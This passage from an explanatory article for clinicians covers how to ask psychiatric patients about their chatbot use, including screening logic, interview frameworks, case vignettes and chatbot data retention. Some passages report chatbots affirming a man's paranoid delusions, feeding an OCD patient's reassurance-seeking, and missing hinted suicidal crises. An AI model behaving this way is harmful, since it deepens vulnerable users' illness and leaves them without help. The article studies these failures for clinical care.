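The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), which grades preventive care, considers this enough for adults. The USPSTF's *Clinical Summary* gives screening and brief counselling a grade of B, and most US insurers must cover services graded A or B at no cost to the patient. In an August 2025 draft, the panel proposed keeping this advice. According to AcademyHealth's *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It* (2026), a partly new panel took up the draft on 19 November 2026.

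The Task Force makes no recommendation on alcohol screening for adolescents because it considers the evidence insufficient. Several short questionnaires identify alcohol use disorder in this age group fairly well, but the AHRQ reviewers found only five counselling trials, and each measured drinking differently. Teenagers are also prominent in the argument for asking about chatbots, but even the comparison with alcohol does not support a screening programme for them.

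### What AI use shares with drinking

AI use resembles drinking in several ways. Both are common. About half of US adults drank in the past month, and 30% of the German patients who answered had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Both are harmless for many people. Patients under-report drinking, and many don't tell their therapists about using chatbots. Both can also be tied to symptoms, since an anxious person may turn to alcohol or ChatGPT late at night.

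But nobody knows how much AI use is harmful. US guidance defines a standard drink as 14 grams of alcohol, so a clinician can add up a week's drinking and compare it with a limit. An hour with a chatbot isn't a standard unit like this. One patient might spend it drafting a job application, while another might take only ten minutes to ask twenty times whether the door is locked. In the large US survey described earlier, people who used AI several times a day had no more depressive symptoms than people who used it once a day.

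Clinicians also lack a validated questionnaire for AI use. McBain and colleagues asked young people how often they used chatbots for advice and how helpful they found it, but those questions have no cut-off for harm. Bernaerts and colleagues note the lack of validated methods for assessing how language models affect their users.

The biggest gap is in what to do about a positive answer. For a heavy drinker, drinking less is usually a sensible goal. Using a chatbot less may help someone who is losing sleep because of it, but someone who uses it to get through panic attacks could lose a useful source of support. Researchers have to decide what a brief intervention for AI use should change before they can test one.

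### Sleep and diet get questions without scores

Clinicians ask nearly every mental health patient about sleep, usually without a questionnaire. Poor sleep can be a symptom of depression, a side effect of medication or the result of a new baby, and the clinician finds out which by asking more. There are scored questionnaires and a well-tested talking therapy for insomnia, but clinicians also ask about sleep when a patient will never need either, because the answer helps them understand the rest of the history.

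A question about meals may likewise reveal an eating disorder, a loss of appetite from depression, or a patient who can't afford food. In 2022 the Task Force found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening for eating disorders in people without signs of one, but that is no reason for a psychiatrist to stop asking about appetite. Asking can also be useful even if dietary advice has only a small effect. According to AcademyHealth, reviewers at the November 2026 meeting reported that lifestyle counselling to prevent heart disease had small effects.

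This is a better model for asking about AI, but it has limits too. Changes in sleep and appetite are among the diagnostic criteria for depression, and a reduced need for sleep is one of the criteria for mania. AI use isn't a criterion for any mental disorder. A clinician knows to consider mania if a patient sleeps three hours a night and feels wonderful, but would first need to find out what the conversations are about if the patient spent three hours a night talking to Claude.

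Everyone eats and sleeps, so questions about diet and sleep don't single anyone out. Asking about AI is more like asking about religion, social media or close friends, because many patients answer no. Shah and Morrin suggest asking about chatbots in the psychosocial history, the part of the interview about work, home and relationships. Clinicians would ask which models a patient uses, for what purpose and how often, and how this affects work and relationships. AI use probably fits better in the psychosocial history than in a list of health habits.

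### The conditions for a screening programme

In 1968 J.M.G. Wilson and Gunnar Jungner set out ten conditions for screening in *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, a World Health Organization report. Health officials still use versions of the list. Applying it here requires specifying the problem to screen for. The table covers harm from using a chatbot, because chatbot use is not a disease.

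| Condition (paraphrased) | Unhealthy drinking | Harmful chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
| The problem is important | Yes | Serious in some cases, but how common is unknown |
| An accepted treatment exists | Brief counselling, and treatment for alcohol use disorder | No tested treatment |
| Services can diagnose and treat it | Yes, though many patients miss out | Few clinicians have training |
| It has a recognisable early stage | Often, as heavy drinking | Not established |
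| A suitable test exists | AUDIT-C | No validated test |
| People accept the test | Generally | Likely, but untested |
| Its usual course is understood | Largely | No |
| Clinicians agree whom to treat | Yes, using limits and diagnostic criteria | No |
| The cost is reasonable | Probably, since counselling is brief | Unknown |
| Screening continues over time | Yes, often yearly | Possible |

Chatbot use is clearly not a suitable target for screening, but some of the gaps would be easier to close than others. Clinicians could easily repeat the question, for example. The Military Health System's *Screening for Alcohol Misuse* cites a 2015 guideline that recommends yearly alcohol screening in general medical and mental health care. Kahlon and colleagues likewise want clinicians to return to the subject of AI at later visits.

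The usual course of the problem will be much harder to establish. A patient's habit of asking a chatbot for reassurance every night might get steadily worse, stay the same for years or stop within a month, and few studies have followed such patients to find out. Without that knowledge, a clinician can't tell whether finding the problem early helps. The products also keep changing, whereas alcohol has the same effects from one year to the next. A questionnaire that researchers validated on users of one chatbot might work poorly after an update changes how the chatbot responds.

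None of this counts against asking a routine question, because Wilson and Jungner wrote their conditions for programmes that search for disease in people who seem well. Routine questions such as "Who do you live with?" would fail most of those conditions.

### What a screening test might find

Calling the question a screening test could mislead, as an example with invented figures shows. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 200 use chatbots for support, and this use is harming 10 of them. A questionnaire for these users has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 80% of those harmed, and a specificity of 90%, so it correctly clears 90% of the other users.

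| | Harmed | Not harmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 19 | 27 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 171 | 173 |
| All users | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Only 8 of the 27 people flagged, or about 30%, are being harmed. The test performs well by ordinary standards, but unharmed users outnumber harmed ones 19 to one, so even a small error rate produces more false alarms than true cases. If chatbots were harming only 2 of the 200 users, about 7% of the flags would be correct.

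The same test is more useful when the problem is more common. About 11% of US adults have alcohol use disorder. Among 1,000 adults, a test with the same accuracy would flag 88 of the 110 who have the disorder and 89 of the 890 who don't, so about half of the people flagged would have it.

The questionnaire would still save some work. A clinician would discuss AI use in depth with 27 users instead of all 200, but would miss two people. Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens to those two. They may be worse off than without the questionnaire if the clinician takes their low scores as proof that all is well.

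Researchers can't yet replace the invented figures with real ones. They could estimate how many patients use chatbots, but they can't measure sensitivity without an agreed way to decide who has been harmed. Clinicians can ask a routine question without one, because a yes only starts a conversation with the patient.

### Objections to asking everyone

First appointments are already short of time, but an opening question adds little. If it takes half a minute, and the clinician spends five more minutes with each patient who says yes (three in ten at the German clinic), the average is two minutes per patient. A full interview for everyone would take much longer. Hudon and his co-authors suggest 28 questions in the main text of their guide, which at a minute each would take nearly half of an hour-long first appointment.

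A more serious version of this objection is that health services can add a question without making time to respond to the answers, as experience with alcohol suggests. EconoTimes' *Study Finds 4% of Adults Reporting Heavy Drinking Got Brief Care* (2026) describes an analysis of US survey data from 2022 to 2024. Among adults who had recently used health care, 69% reported alcohol screening, but only 4% of adults who reported heavy drinking said they had received brief counselling. The two percentages cover different groups, so the gap isn't an exact measure of missed care. Even so, a clinic that adds a question about AI to its intake form should also decide who will read the answers.

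Asking about AI use may make ordinary behaviour look like illness. A patient who uses ChatGPT to plan a difficult phone call may wonder why a psychiatrist wants to know. Hudon and his co-authors reply that clinicians already ask about sleep, social media and sexual health without presuming anything is wrong. This is a fair answer for the opening question, but it works less well for the later part of Saba and Weeks's conversation, in which the clinician offers to explain the risks of using chatbots for emotional support. Clinicians don't usually offer to explain the risks of turning to family for support. If a patient has used a chatbot twice, skipping the risks or keeping them to a sentence about privacy would be more consistent with a neutral approach.

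Saba told NPR that AI use, like substance use, is not necessarily good or bad, but many patients will not hear the comparison that way. If an intake form lists AI between cannabis and alcohol, they may take it for another bad habit and play down their use. In the same interview, Saba also compared using AI with consulting a friend, which is a better guide to where the question should go. A clinician can ask about AI in the same non-judgemental way as about substances, but put the question beside "Who do you turn to when things are difficult?"

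Kahlon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that asking about AI use improves psychiatric outcomes. Supporters can reply that clinicians ask many routine questions, such as where a patient works, without waiting for a trial, but that reply could justify asking about almost anything, including pets and video games. Better reasons to ask about AI are that many patients use it for their mental health, that they often don't volunteer this, and that the answer sometimes changes what a clinician would do. These reasons justify a brief question, but not a long compulsory interview or a requirement that every clinic report its figures.

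### Whether the question itself could do harm

Clinicians once worried that asking patients about suicide might prompt suicidal thoughts. Researchers have tested this, and their results give some idea of whether asking about AI use could cause distress.

In *Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs* (2005), Gould, Marrocco and colleagues randomly assigned 2,342 students at six New York State high schools to a survey with or without questions about suicide, then surveyed everyone again two days later. Suicidal thoughts were about as common among students who had already answered the suicide questions (4.7%) as among the others (3.9%), and the groups reported similar levels of distress. Students with depression or a previous suicide attempt seemed, if anything, to do slightly better when asked. In *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?*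 (2014), Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues reviewed 13 studies and found no statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts in any of them.

If a direct question about suicide doesn't generally upset people, a neutral question about ChatGPT is unlikely to. But the suicide research doesn't rule out a different risk, that the question could encourage patients to start using ChatGPT. A clinician who follows Saba's wording tells patients that many people use it for emotional support. Because ChatGPT is free and readily available, a lonely patient who had never considered this might try it that evening, especially after hearing about it from a trusted professional.

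No one has measured how often this happens. Since about half of US adults already use chatbots, many patients will have had the idea anyway. A clinician concerned about a particular patient, such as one with a recent psychotic episode, could leave out the remark about other people and ask, "Do you ever talk things over with an AI system?" Without that remark, though, a patient who feels embarrassed may be more likely to say no.

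### One question for everyone, or more for some

Experts disagree about how routinely clinicians should ask patients about AI use. Saba and Weeks want it to be a regular subject in mental health care. Hudon and his co-authors also call assessment of AI use an extension of ordinary history taking, but they think its depth should depend on "clinical relevance, presenting concerns, and available interview time". Their guide is meant for cases where a patient has disclosed AI use or the clinician judges it relevant.

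Clinicians often can't tell whether a patient's AI use is relevant until they have asked about it. A man who comes for help with insomnia may give no sign that he spends half the night talking to a companion chatbot. If clinicians ask only when they suspect AI use is relevant, they will probably ask more young patients and fewer older ones. That would match the overall pattern of use, but it would miss the one in ten German patients aged 60 and over who had consulted a chatbot about their mental health.

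The two positions are compatible if clinicians ask everyone the opening question and only some patients the longer set. Someone who uses Gemini for recipes needs no follow-up, but someone who relies on a chatbot every night, has begun to avoid friends or is in a first episode of psychosis needs much more. Hudon and his co-authors come close to this when they write that clinicians should learn to recognise when "brief inquiry is sufficient". But they don't explicitly recommend asking every patient the opening question, so their approach depends too heavily on patients raising the subject themselves.

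### A trial of asking

Kahlon and colleagues propose a randomised trial of clinical practice rather than of chatbots. Clinicians would ask one group of patients structured questions about their AI use and briefly counsel them on using it critically. The other group would have the usual intake interview.

The main outcomes would be patients' trust in their clinician, their adherence to treatment and the accuracy of their diagnosis. The researchers would also check whether patients harmed themselves, became anxious about their health or emotionally dependent on a chatbot, or had new or worsening symptoms of psychosis or mania. Alongside the trial, Kahlon and colleagues want studies that record patients' AI use when they enter psychiatric care and follow them over time. These could help show which patterns of use come before a decline.

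The trial would address the most important gap in the evidence, but the outline leaves several problems to solve. It combines asking and counselling, so a good result would not show which helped. Adding a third group, whose clinicians asked about AI but gave no counselling, would separate the two. It would also make sense to assign clinics, rather than individual patients, to each approach, because a clinician who has learned to ask about AI can't easily avoid asking patients in the comparison group.

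Another problem is that most patients in the trial would have no AI use to discuss. Suppose that 30% use chatbots for their mental health, and that counselling raises the share of these users who keep to treatment from 50% to 60%. If it has no effect on anyone else, the share among all patients rises only to 53%. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 4,300 patients in each group to detect that difference reliably. Comparing only the users would take fewer than 400 in each group, who could be found among roughly 1,300 patients per group. Either comparison would need more patients if whole clinics, rather than individuals, were assigned to each group.

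To compare only the users, researchers would have to identify them in both groups, including the group whose clinicians don't ask. They could give every patient a confidential questionnaire that the clinicians never see. But this might prompt some patients in the usual-care group to mention their chatbot use, which would make the groups more alike. The alcohol trials suggest this could happen, since drinking also fell among people who received no counselling.

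The proposed outcomes do not include depression or anxiety scores, although patients and insurers would want to know whether people got better. The trial also would not count patients who start using a chatbot for support after the clinician mentions it. A short follow-up questionnaire could measure both.

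## How to take an AI history

When a patient says yes to the opening question, the clinician still knows very little about how they use the chatbot. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* has the fullest set of follow-up questions, and several shorter guides cover many of the same topics. All are organised expert advice, and none reports any tests with patients.

### The five AWARE domains

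AWARE stands for AI use, why, attachment, reality and risk, and effect on functioning. Hudon and his co-authors designed it mainly for teaching, and clinicians can cover the domains in any order.

| Domain | What the clinician wants to learn | Sample question | Reasons to look more closely |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use | Which products, how often, and what the patient shares with them | "Which AI tools do you use? How often?" | Hours of use every day, or no other source of emotional support |
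| Why | What need the chatbot meets | "What needs does AI meet that other resources do not?" | Use for reassurance, loneliness or distress, especially if it pushes out other support |
| Attachment | What the chatbot means to the patient emotionally | "What is it like when you are unable to use AI?" | Dependence, or a chatbot taking the place of people |
| Reality and risk | Whether the conversations affect beliefs, treatment or safety | "Has AI changed your beliefs or treatment decisions?" | Delusions, refusing treatment, stopping medication, suicidal thoughts, self-harm or violence |
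| Effect on functioning | What has changed in daily life | "How, if at all, has using AI changed your sleep?" | Lost sleep, trouble at work, or withdrawal from people or treatment |

The four questions about AI use in the main text all concern the information a patient shares, such as whether they have uploaded medical records. Questions about frequency appear only in a summary table. A clinician who worked from the main text alone might learn that a patient had uploaded a blood test but miss that they talk to the chatbot every night. Asking about frequency first makes more sense, with privacy left until the patient has described an ordinary conversation.

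Hudon and his co-authors think that why a patient uses AI is often more informative than how much they use it. A patient who spends an hour a day asking AI whether a headache is a tumour needs more follow-up questions than one who spends that hour on job applications. Hudon and his co-authors suggest asking patients in which situations they choose AI and in which they choose a person. This is better than the shorter question in their summary table, "Why do you prefer it?", because many patients don't prefer AI.

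Attachment has its own domain because a bond with a chatbot can matter even when the patient is safe, in touch with reality and managing well at work. Hudon and his co-authors warn against assuming that patients progress in stages from liking a chatbot to depending on it. They cite a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, in which a small subgroup said that talking to it had interrupted suicidal thoughts. Those reports don't prove that Replika prevented any deaths, but a clinician who assumed the bond was harmful could talk a patient out of something that helps. The easiest way to find out how strong the bond is may be to ask how the patient reacted on a real occasion, such as the last time the app was down or the free messages ran out. Being unable to sleep suggests a stronger bond than being annoyed for an evening.

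"Reality and risk" combines two subjects, mostly for convenience. For beliefs, one of the most useful questions is whether AI has responded to the patient's beliefs or experiences differently from other people. If the patient answers that everyone else thinks they're imagining it, the clinician learns that the patient holds an unusual belief and that the chatbot goes along with it.

For safety, the clinician asks whether the patient has discussed suicide or self-harm with a chatbot, turned to one in a crisis, or changed treatment because of one. If the patient says yes, the clinician does an ordinary risk assessment, which AWARE doesn't provide. The clinician shouldn't be reassured by a no, because many suicidal people have never told a chatbot about it. The clinician should also ask about access to lethal means, whatever the chatbot said. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) argues that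 an unsecured firearm is more dangerous than any chatbot.

It also helps to ask exactly what the patient typed. Sentio researchers tested six popular chatbots on simulated crises, and none met clinical standards. They did reasonably well when the user stated the crisis outright and less well when the user only hinted at it. A patient who wrote that everyone would be better off soon, and got back tips for a stressful week, may have concluded that nobody would take them seriously.

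The questions about functioning are the easiest to answer, since patients usually know details such as when they went to bed. Hudon and his co-authors want clinicians to record benefits as well as harms, because a patient who uses AI may cope better with anxiety but also see less of their friends.

Hudon and his co-authors chose AWARE's five domains themselves after reading the literature, without a formal consensus process, and they call them provisional. They don't intend AWARE as a diagnostic tool, a screening test or a way to predict risk. Some of the domains overlap on purpose, so counting how many raise a concern wouldn't give a meaningful score. They propose first asking clinicians and patients whether the domains cover the right subjects, then studying whether AWARE leads to better histories.

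### Torous's five headings

Torous offers a shorter list for use once a patient has disclosed chatbot use. He developed it with his group of clinicians, who work on six continents.

- Dose and pattern: how often, for how long, and at what times of day or night.
- Content: what the patient talks about, and whether they keep returning to the same topics.
- Function: what they get from it, and what it feels like afterwards.
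- Substitution: whether it is replacing something that used to help, such as group therapy or time with other people.
- The chatbot itself: which one it is, and whether the patient would be willing to share a transcript.

The list overlaps heavily with AWARE, but it adds a question about how the patient feels after using AI. The answer can help distinguish reassurance-seeking, where relief fades within minutes, from a way of coping that keeps the patient calm until morning. Asking about repeated topics also helps, because a patient who has had the same conversation forty times is probably not getting what they need from it.

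Torous's headings don't include suicide, medication or unusual beliefs, so a clinician who uses them should add AWARE's questions about reality and risk. I expect most clinicians with only five minutes would learn more from a few specific questions than from rushing through either list. They could ask about the patient's most recent chatbot conversation, how it left the patient feeling, what the patient would have done without the chatbot, and whether it has affected the patient's safety or treatment.

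Torous is also concerned about very long conversations. In the American Psychiatric Association podcast *What Psychiatrists Need to Know About AI with Dr. John Torous*, he describes Stanford research on chat logs from people who had come to serious harm, including some who died by suicide. The average log contained more than 5,000 messages. He advises patients to reset a chatbot's memory if they pass 1,000 messages or develop personal or romantic feelings towards it.

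By his account, the researchers collected logs only from people who had come to harm, so the average doesn't show how often long conversations end badly. The limit of 1,000 messages is his own rule of thumb. Given his concern, a clinician could easily ask whether the patient starts a new conversation each time or keeps adding to an old one, a question neither list includes. The clinician can also ask whether the chatbot remembers what the patient told it last month.

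Clinicians who want practice can take a free interactive course from Torous's team. It covers literacy, risks, recognition, documentation, response and output. Participants learn how language models work, which patterns of use need further assessment, and how to respond when a patient describes a worrying experience. Torous gives no results showing that people who take the course ask better questions. On the podcast, he also recommends that clinicians try the chatbots with made-up cases, never with patient information. An hour of this would probably help them follow a patient's account of a chatbot much more easily.

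### GUIDE and the "artificial third"

AWARE and Torous's headings cover a single interview. *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* (Brenner, Gutwald and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole course of treatment, from the first paperwork to the last session. Its framework, GUIDE, asks the clinician to gather information about how the patient uses AI, understand what is known about the particular tool, inform the patient about its benefits and limits, document what matters, and later evaluate whether it is helping.

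Brenner and colleagues suggest that clinicians first list several uses of AI, including information, support, journaling and decisions, and ask whether any of them "have been important to you". The broad list should prompt patients who keep a diary with a chatbot to mention it, even if they would never call it emotional support. But the word "important" could lead others to answer no, such as a man who asks ChatGPT every evening whether he locked the door and thinks of it as a silly habit. Brenner and colleagues also want clinicians to explain that answering is voluntary and that they aren't asking in order to police anything.

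The JAMA Psychiatry proposal suggests that clinicians interpret the answers by asking whether the patient's AI use is "a bridge toward therapeutic goals or a detour around them". This depends on the patient's goals as well as on the chatbot. Asking a chatbot to plan every meal may be progress for a patient trying to eat regularly after months of depression, but avoidance for one trying to eat without rules.

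GUIDE also covers the end of therapy, which the other frameworks leave out. A patient may well use a chatbot more once weekly appointments stop, so the clinician and patient agree beforehand which signs mean the patient should return. Brenner and colleagues acknowledge that GUIDE is unvalidated and that they developed it without patients.

They also say clinicians should never demand private conversation logs. Torous's request for a transcript is compatible with this as long as the patient can easily refuse.

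*Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, the policy brief that calls the chatbot an "artificial third", also treats a patient's AI use as a clue to how therapy is going. If a patient tells ChatGPT, rather than her therapist, how hurt she was when the therapist forgot her sister's name, she has a safe place to complain but the therapist loses the chance to apologise. A therapist could ask, "Have you ever talked to it about our sessions?"

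Torous's experience gives this idea some support. He says on the podcast that some of his patients hadn't mentioned using AI because they thought it might hurt their therapist's feelings. They were protecting the relationship, which is a different motive from shame. His practice now asks every patient, and he recommends making it clear that saying yes won't offend anyone. This one-sentence reassurance would be worth adding to any of the frameworks.

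### What professional bodies advise

Five months before Saba and Weeks's article appeared, the American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) told clinicians to ask patients proactively about chatbots and wellness apps. It also encourages patients to tell their health providers which tools they use. It advises clinicians to help patients set boundaries for how and when they use a chatbot, and to return to the subject regularly. In its example, a patient with social anxiety practises introductions with a chatbot. This can be a reasonable addition to therapy, but the clinician should remind the patient to practise with people too.

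The advisory also tells clinicians to "screen for vulnerability-specific risks", although no validated screening test exists. In practice, this means asking some patients more questions. The clinician should look for reassurance-seeking in people with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder, and check whether the chatbot has replaced human company for isolated people. The advisory also singles out patients with autism, psychosis, substance misuse, aggressive thoughts or a history of self-harm.

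The JAMA Psychiatry proposal contains no sample questions. The American Psychological Association's *Discussing AI use in therapy* later supplied some, adapted from Saba and Weeks. Brenner and colleagues complain that guidance from the major organisations doesn't tell clinicians what to ask at intake. That is a fair criticism of the ethics guidance and app evaluation model they cite, but *Discussing AI use in therapy* does include an opening question for intake.

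In June 2026 the American Psychological Association published a guide that advises the public to check health information from AI with a practitioner, to ask chatbots for strategies that fit research-backed therapies, and to keep AI from interfering with sleep, hobbies, school, work or social life. A clinician can turn this advice into questions. For example, asking "When it suggests something, do you check it with anyone?" is less intrusive than asking a patient whether they trust a chatbot too much.

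The American Psychiatric Association doesn't seem to have published comparable written guidance on asking patients about AI use. Its new Council on Digital Health, Innovation, and Technology, which Torous chairs, plans to work on education, policy and evaluation. For now, the podcast is the closest thing to advice from the association, but it isn't independent of the five headings because both come from the same person.

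Guidance outside the United States is less clear. Brenner and colleagues cite British and Canadian guidance on software as a medical device, and Australian guidance for clinicians who use AI in their own work. Both subjects differ from a patient's private use of ChatGPT. In Germany, psychiatrists have called for standards on the use of AI, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Psychiater setzen sich für Standards beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz ein* (2026). Such standards could eventually cover how to interview patients, or they could cover only clinicians' own tools.

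Nadkarni and colleagues, doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital, have written advice for primary care, where many patients first mention a mental health problem. They suggest starting with what the patient needs and then considering whether a chatbot suits it. Symptom tracking and practising skills between appointments are reasonable uses. A chatbot is not a substitute for care when a patient has active suicidal thoughts, psychosis or severe substance use.

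The journal's companion guide, *How to Counsel Patients About Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, turns this into eight steps. The second is to establish whether the chatbot supplements or replaces care, a question that all the frameworks include in some form. Most of the other steps involve giving advice, such as explaining the evidence and discussing privacy, so they are more useful after the history than during it.

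### The man who left his support group

Torous describes a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who has left his support group and spends hours each night with a chatbot that he says understands him. The description ends there, so the dialogue below and the details of the man's obsession are fictional.

The clinician begins by asking about a particular night, because people remember last night better than they can estimate an average. "When did you start talking to the AI yesterday evening, and when did you stop?" A patient with anxiety says he started at about eleven and put the phone down after two. The clinician now knows that he is losing sleep, which could be making his anxiety worse.

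The clinician asks the patient what he was talking to the chatbot about. "The drive home," he says. "I went over a bump near the school and I wanted to know if it could have been a person." The clinician asks whether he put that to the chatbot once. "No. I kept remembering other bits, so I'd tell it those and ask again." Before this answer, loneliness might have explained his chatbot use. His repeated questions suggest that he is using the chatbot for a compulsion, an act that someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder repeats to relieve an obsessive fear.

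The clinician then asks how he felt when the AI answered, and he says, "Fine. For about ten minutes." This is Torous's question about what it feels like afterwards, and the man's answer shows the reassurance wearing off. If he had said he felt calm and went to sleep, the clinician would have less reason to suspect a compulsion.

"Did you ever take that sort of worry to the group?" "I used to. They won't answer it. They ask me what I'd do if I never found out." The group was helping him live with uncertainty, which is a central part of treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and he has left it for a chatbot that will always answer. When he says that the chatbot understands him, he may mean that it gives him the reassurance the group refused to give.

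The clinician asks the patient whether he started using the chatbot before or after he left the group. He says he had been using it for about a month before he left. That fits the idea that the chatbot replaced the group, though he might have left anyway. If he had left first, perhaps after an argument with another member, the clinician would want to hear about the argument.

"Would you be willing to read me one of its replies?" the clinician asks. "It's fine if you'd rather not." The patient scrolls for a while and reads one out. It says that hitting a person would have felt very different, and that his worry shows how much he cares about others. The reply is kind and probably accurate, but for this man it is more reassurance.

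The history still doesn't cover safety, so the clinician asks directly. "At two in the morning, when you still aren't sure, do you ever think about killing yourself?" He says no. "Have you ever said anything like that to the chatbot?" He says no again, but adds that he once asked it whether he should stop his tablets because they made him tired. He is still taking them. The clinician would not have learned about the tablets by asking only about Torous's five headings.

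The exchange might take five or six minutes. The clinician now has a much better idea of why the man left the group, and has not criticised the chatbot or told him to stop using it. A general question about how he felt about AI would probably have produced more praise for the chatbot.

### A student who prepares for sessions

A second patient, also fictional, is a student in therapy for depression. She tells her therapist that she uses a chatbot "all the time", which sounds more worrying than anything the man said. Most of this use turns out to be for coursework. The evening before each session, she also spends about twenty minutes telling the chatbot about her week, and it helps her choose what to bring up.

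When asked how she feels afterwards, she says, "Like I know what I want to talk about." Before she had the chatbot, she made a list in a notebook and often forgot to bring it. The chatbot hasn't replaced anyone, she sleeps normally, and she comes to sessions better prepared. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Chatbot Risks Take Center Stage* reports a similar real case, which a clinician described at a psychiatric conference. The patient used ChatGPT between sessions for journaling prompts, sorting out priorities and rethinking negative thoughts, while continuing with ordinary care.

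The therapist can also ask the patient, "Was there anything you told the chatbot that didn't make the list?" A chatbot asked to organise a week tends to produce a few tidy topics, and it may leave out something important that the patient mentioned once and then dropped. If she says no, the therapist can move on.

Both patients would say yes to an opening question and say that the chatbot helps. But the student stops when she has her list and takes it to another person, while the man asks the chatbot again and has stopped going to the people who used to help him.

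A patient's AI use can change over time. Nadkarni and colleagues describe Ms A, an anxious paralegal whose anxiety score fell from 16 to 8 and depression score from 14 to 6 after six months with a chatbot. She credited it with helping her reframe negative thoughts. By nine months, as work became more stressful, the scores had risen to 18 and 14. She had noticed that the chatbot mostly mirrored her own language and sometimes worsened her rumination, and she felt cut off from colleagues she used to turn to.

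A single case can't show that the chatbot made her worse, and her job is an obvious alternative explanation. But a clinician who took a careful history at six months and never asked again would have recorded a success. At later visits, it may be enough to ask, "Has anything changed in how you use the chatbot?"

### Adolescents

Clinicians should ask teenagers about AI when their parents are out of the room, and explain beforehand what they would have to pass on. A fourteen-year-old who expects her mother to hear everything has good reason to talk only about homework. Homework is still a good place to start, because few teenagers mind admitting they use AI for it. The clinician can then ask, "Does it ever turn into talking about other things?"

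It helps to mention characters as well as chatbots. A boy who talks every night to a fictional character on Character.AI may not think of this as using AI for support, and might answer more readily if the clinician asks whether he likes talking to any characters. The clinician can then ask what he thinks the character is, and whether he thinks it can really know him. The American Psychological Association warns in its advisory that young people may see AI as more human or more capable than it is.

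The advisory lists hiding chatbot use as a possible sign of over-reliance. In teenagers this is a weak sign, since most young users in McBain's survey had told nobody and teenagers keep many harmless things private. Clinicians can learn more by asking what the teenager thinks would happen if a parent found out. An answer like "He'd take my phone and hit me", rather than "She'd go on about it", calls for the clinician's usual child protection procedures.

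The advisory also points out that a chatbot may be the only private outlet for some young people in unsafe homes or in communities where they can't speak openly. Before advising such a patient to stop, a clinician should find out who else the patient could talk to. If there is nobody, finding someone is more urgent than reducing chatbot use.

Parents can add what they have seen. The advisory suggests watching for changes in sleep or usual activities, withdrawal from other people, and mentions of an AI friend. Torous doubts that technical controls will do much on their own. On the podcast, he cites a study which found that social media use among those aged about 15 to 16 rose in the first three months of Australia's ban for young people. He recommends open discussion and family guidelines instead. These will be easier if the clinician hasn't told the parents what the teenager said in private.

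### Patients with psychosis

Some of AWARE's questions are too abstract for a patient who is acutely unwell. To answer whether they have used AI to work out what is real, patients have to step back from their beliefs, which they may be unable to do. It's easier to ask about particular conversations.

The podcast *AI-Induced Psychosis with Dr. Adrian Preda* describes a case that suggests what to ask patients about. Preda, who edits *Psychiatric News*, used Google's NotebookLM to generate the dialogue from his own written report. The case combines elements of several real tragedies. Brandon, an isolated man of 42, names his companion chatbot Paul and talks to it for hours a day. When he says that his neighbours are watching him, Paul praises him for being so observant. The app remembers earlier conversations, so Paul later treats his suspicions as facts. Brandon comes to believe that Paul is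 a living consciousness trapped in the computer.

A clinician who met Brandon could ask, "What did Paul say when you told him about the neighbours?" and "Does he bring it up himself?" These questions show whether the chatbot is repeating the delusion back to him. The clinician should also ask who or what Brandon thinks Paul is, and whether Paul has said anything about his medication, his family or what he should do next. Brandon may be acting on instructions he thinks he has received, so asking about them is as important as asking someone who hears voices what the voices say.

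The replies may also be harmless in themselves, as they were for the man who took advice about home safety as a personal warning. So after hearing what a chatbot said, the clinician should ask, "What did you take that to mean?" The clinician doesn't need to argue about whether Paul is alive, and an argument at the first meeting could easily persuade Brandon that only Paul believes him.

If the patient is too guarded to answer, relatives may know when the chatbot conversations began and whether that was before the patient's behaviour changed. Even if it was, that wouldn't prove the chatbot caused the illness.

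The policy brief includes a protocol called SAFE AI for therapists who want to use AI in sessions. Its first step is to rule out active psychosis and severe dissociation. That is a reason not to use a chatbot together with a patient who has either condition, but the clinician can still ask about past conversations. Reading a saved conversation is safer than starting a new one because nobody can be sure how the chatbot will respond.

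Preda's first response to a suspected case includes checking safety, doing a clinical assessment and pausing the harmful AI exposure. Pausing needs care with a patient like Brandon. If he believes Paul is conscious and trapped, deleting the app or resetting its memory could seem to him like abandoning or even killing a friend. Before suggesting a break, the clinician should ask what he thinks would happen to Paul if they didn't talk for a week.

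## Privacy, records and what to do with the answer

Once a patient has described their chatbot use, the clinic has whatever the clinician wrote down, and the chatbot company has the conversations themselves. US health privacy law protects the clinic's short note but usually not the company's full transcript, and many users don't know this.

### What the chatbot companies keep

The main providers all let users delete chats and keep them out of training, but the details differ. The table compares the terms for personal accounts in late 2026, taken from OpenAI, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

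| | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Gemini (Google) | Claude (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats | Stay until the user deletes them | Stay for 18 months, unless the user picks another period | Stay in the history until the user deletes them |
| Deleted chats | Gone within 30 days | Copies that human reviewers have seen stay for up to three years | Gone within 30 days |
| Training | Possible unless the user opts out | Possible unless the user turns off "Keep activity" | Only if the setting is on, with de-identified copies kept for up to five years |
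| Private mode | No training, copy kept for up to 30 days | No training, copy kept for 72 hours | No training |

All three companies make exceptions for legal or security reasons. Anthropic, for example, keeps a chat for up to two years if its automated systems flag it as breaking the usage policy.

Opting out of training does less than some users might expect. It covers future conversations but can't remove anything from a model that a company has already trained. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, clicking thumbs up or thumbs down can also make the whole conversation available for training, even if the user has opted out. Someone who has just found a chat comforting could easily do that without thinking. Even after a user opts out, a limited number of OpenAI's staff and contractors may look at conversations to investigate abuse or handle legal matters,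 and Google uses human reviewers for safety whatever the user's settings.

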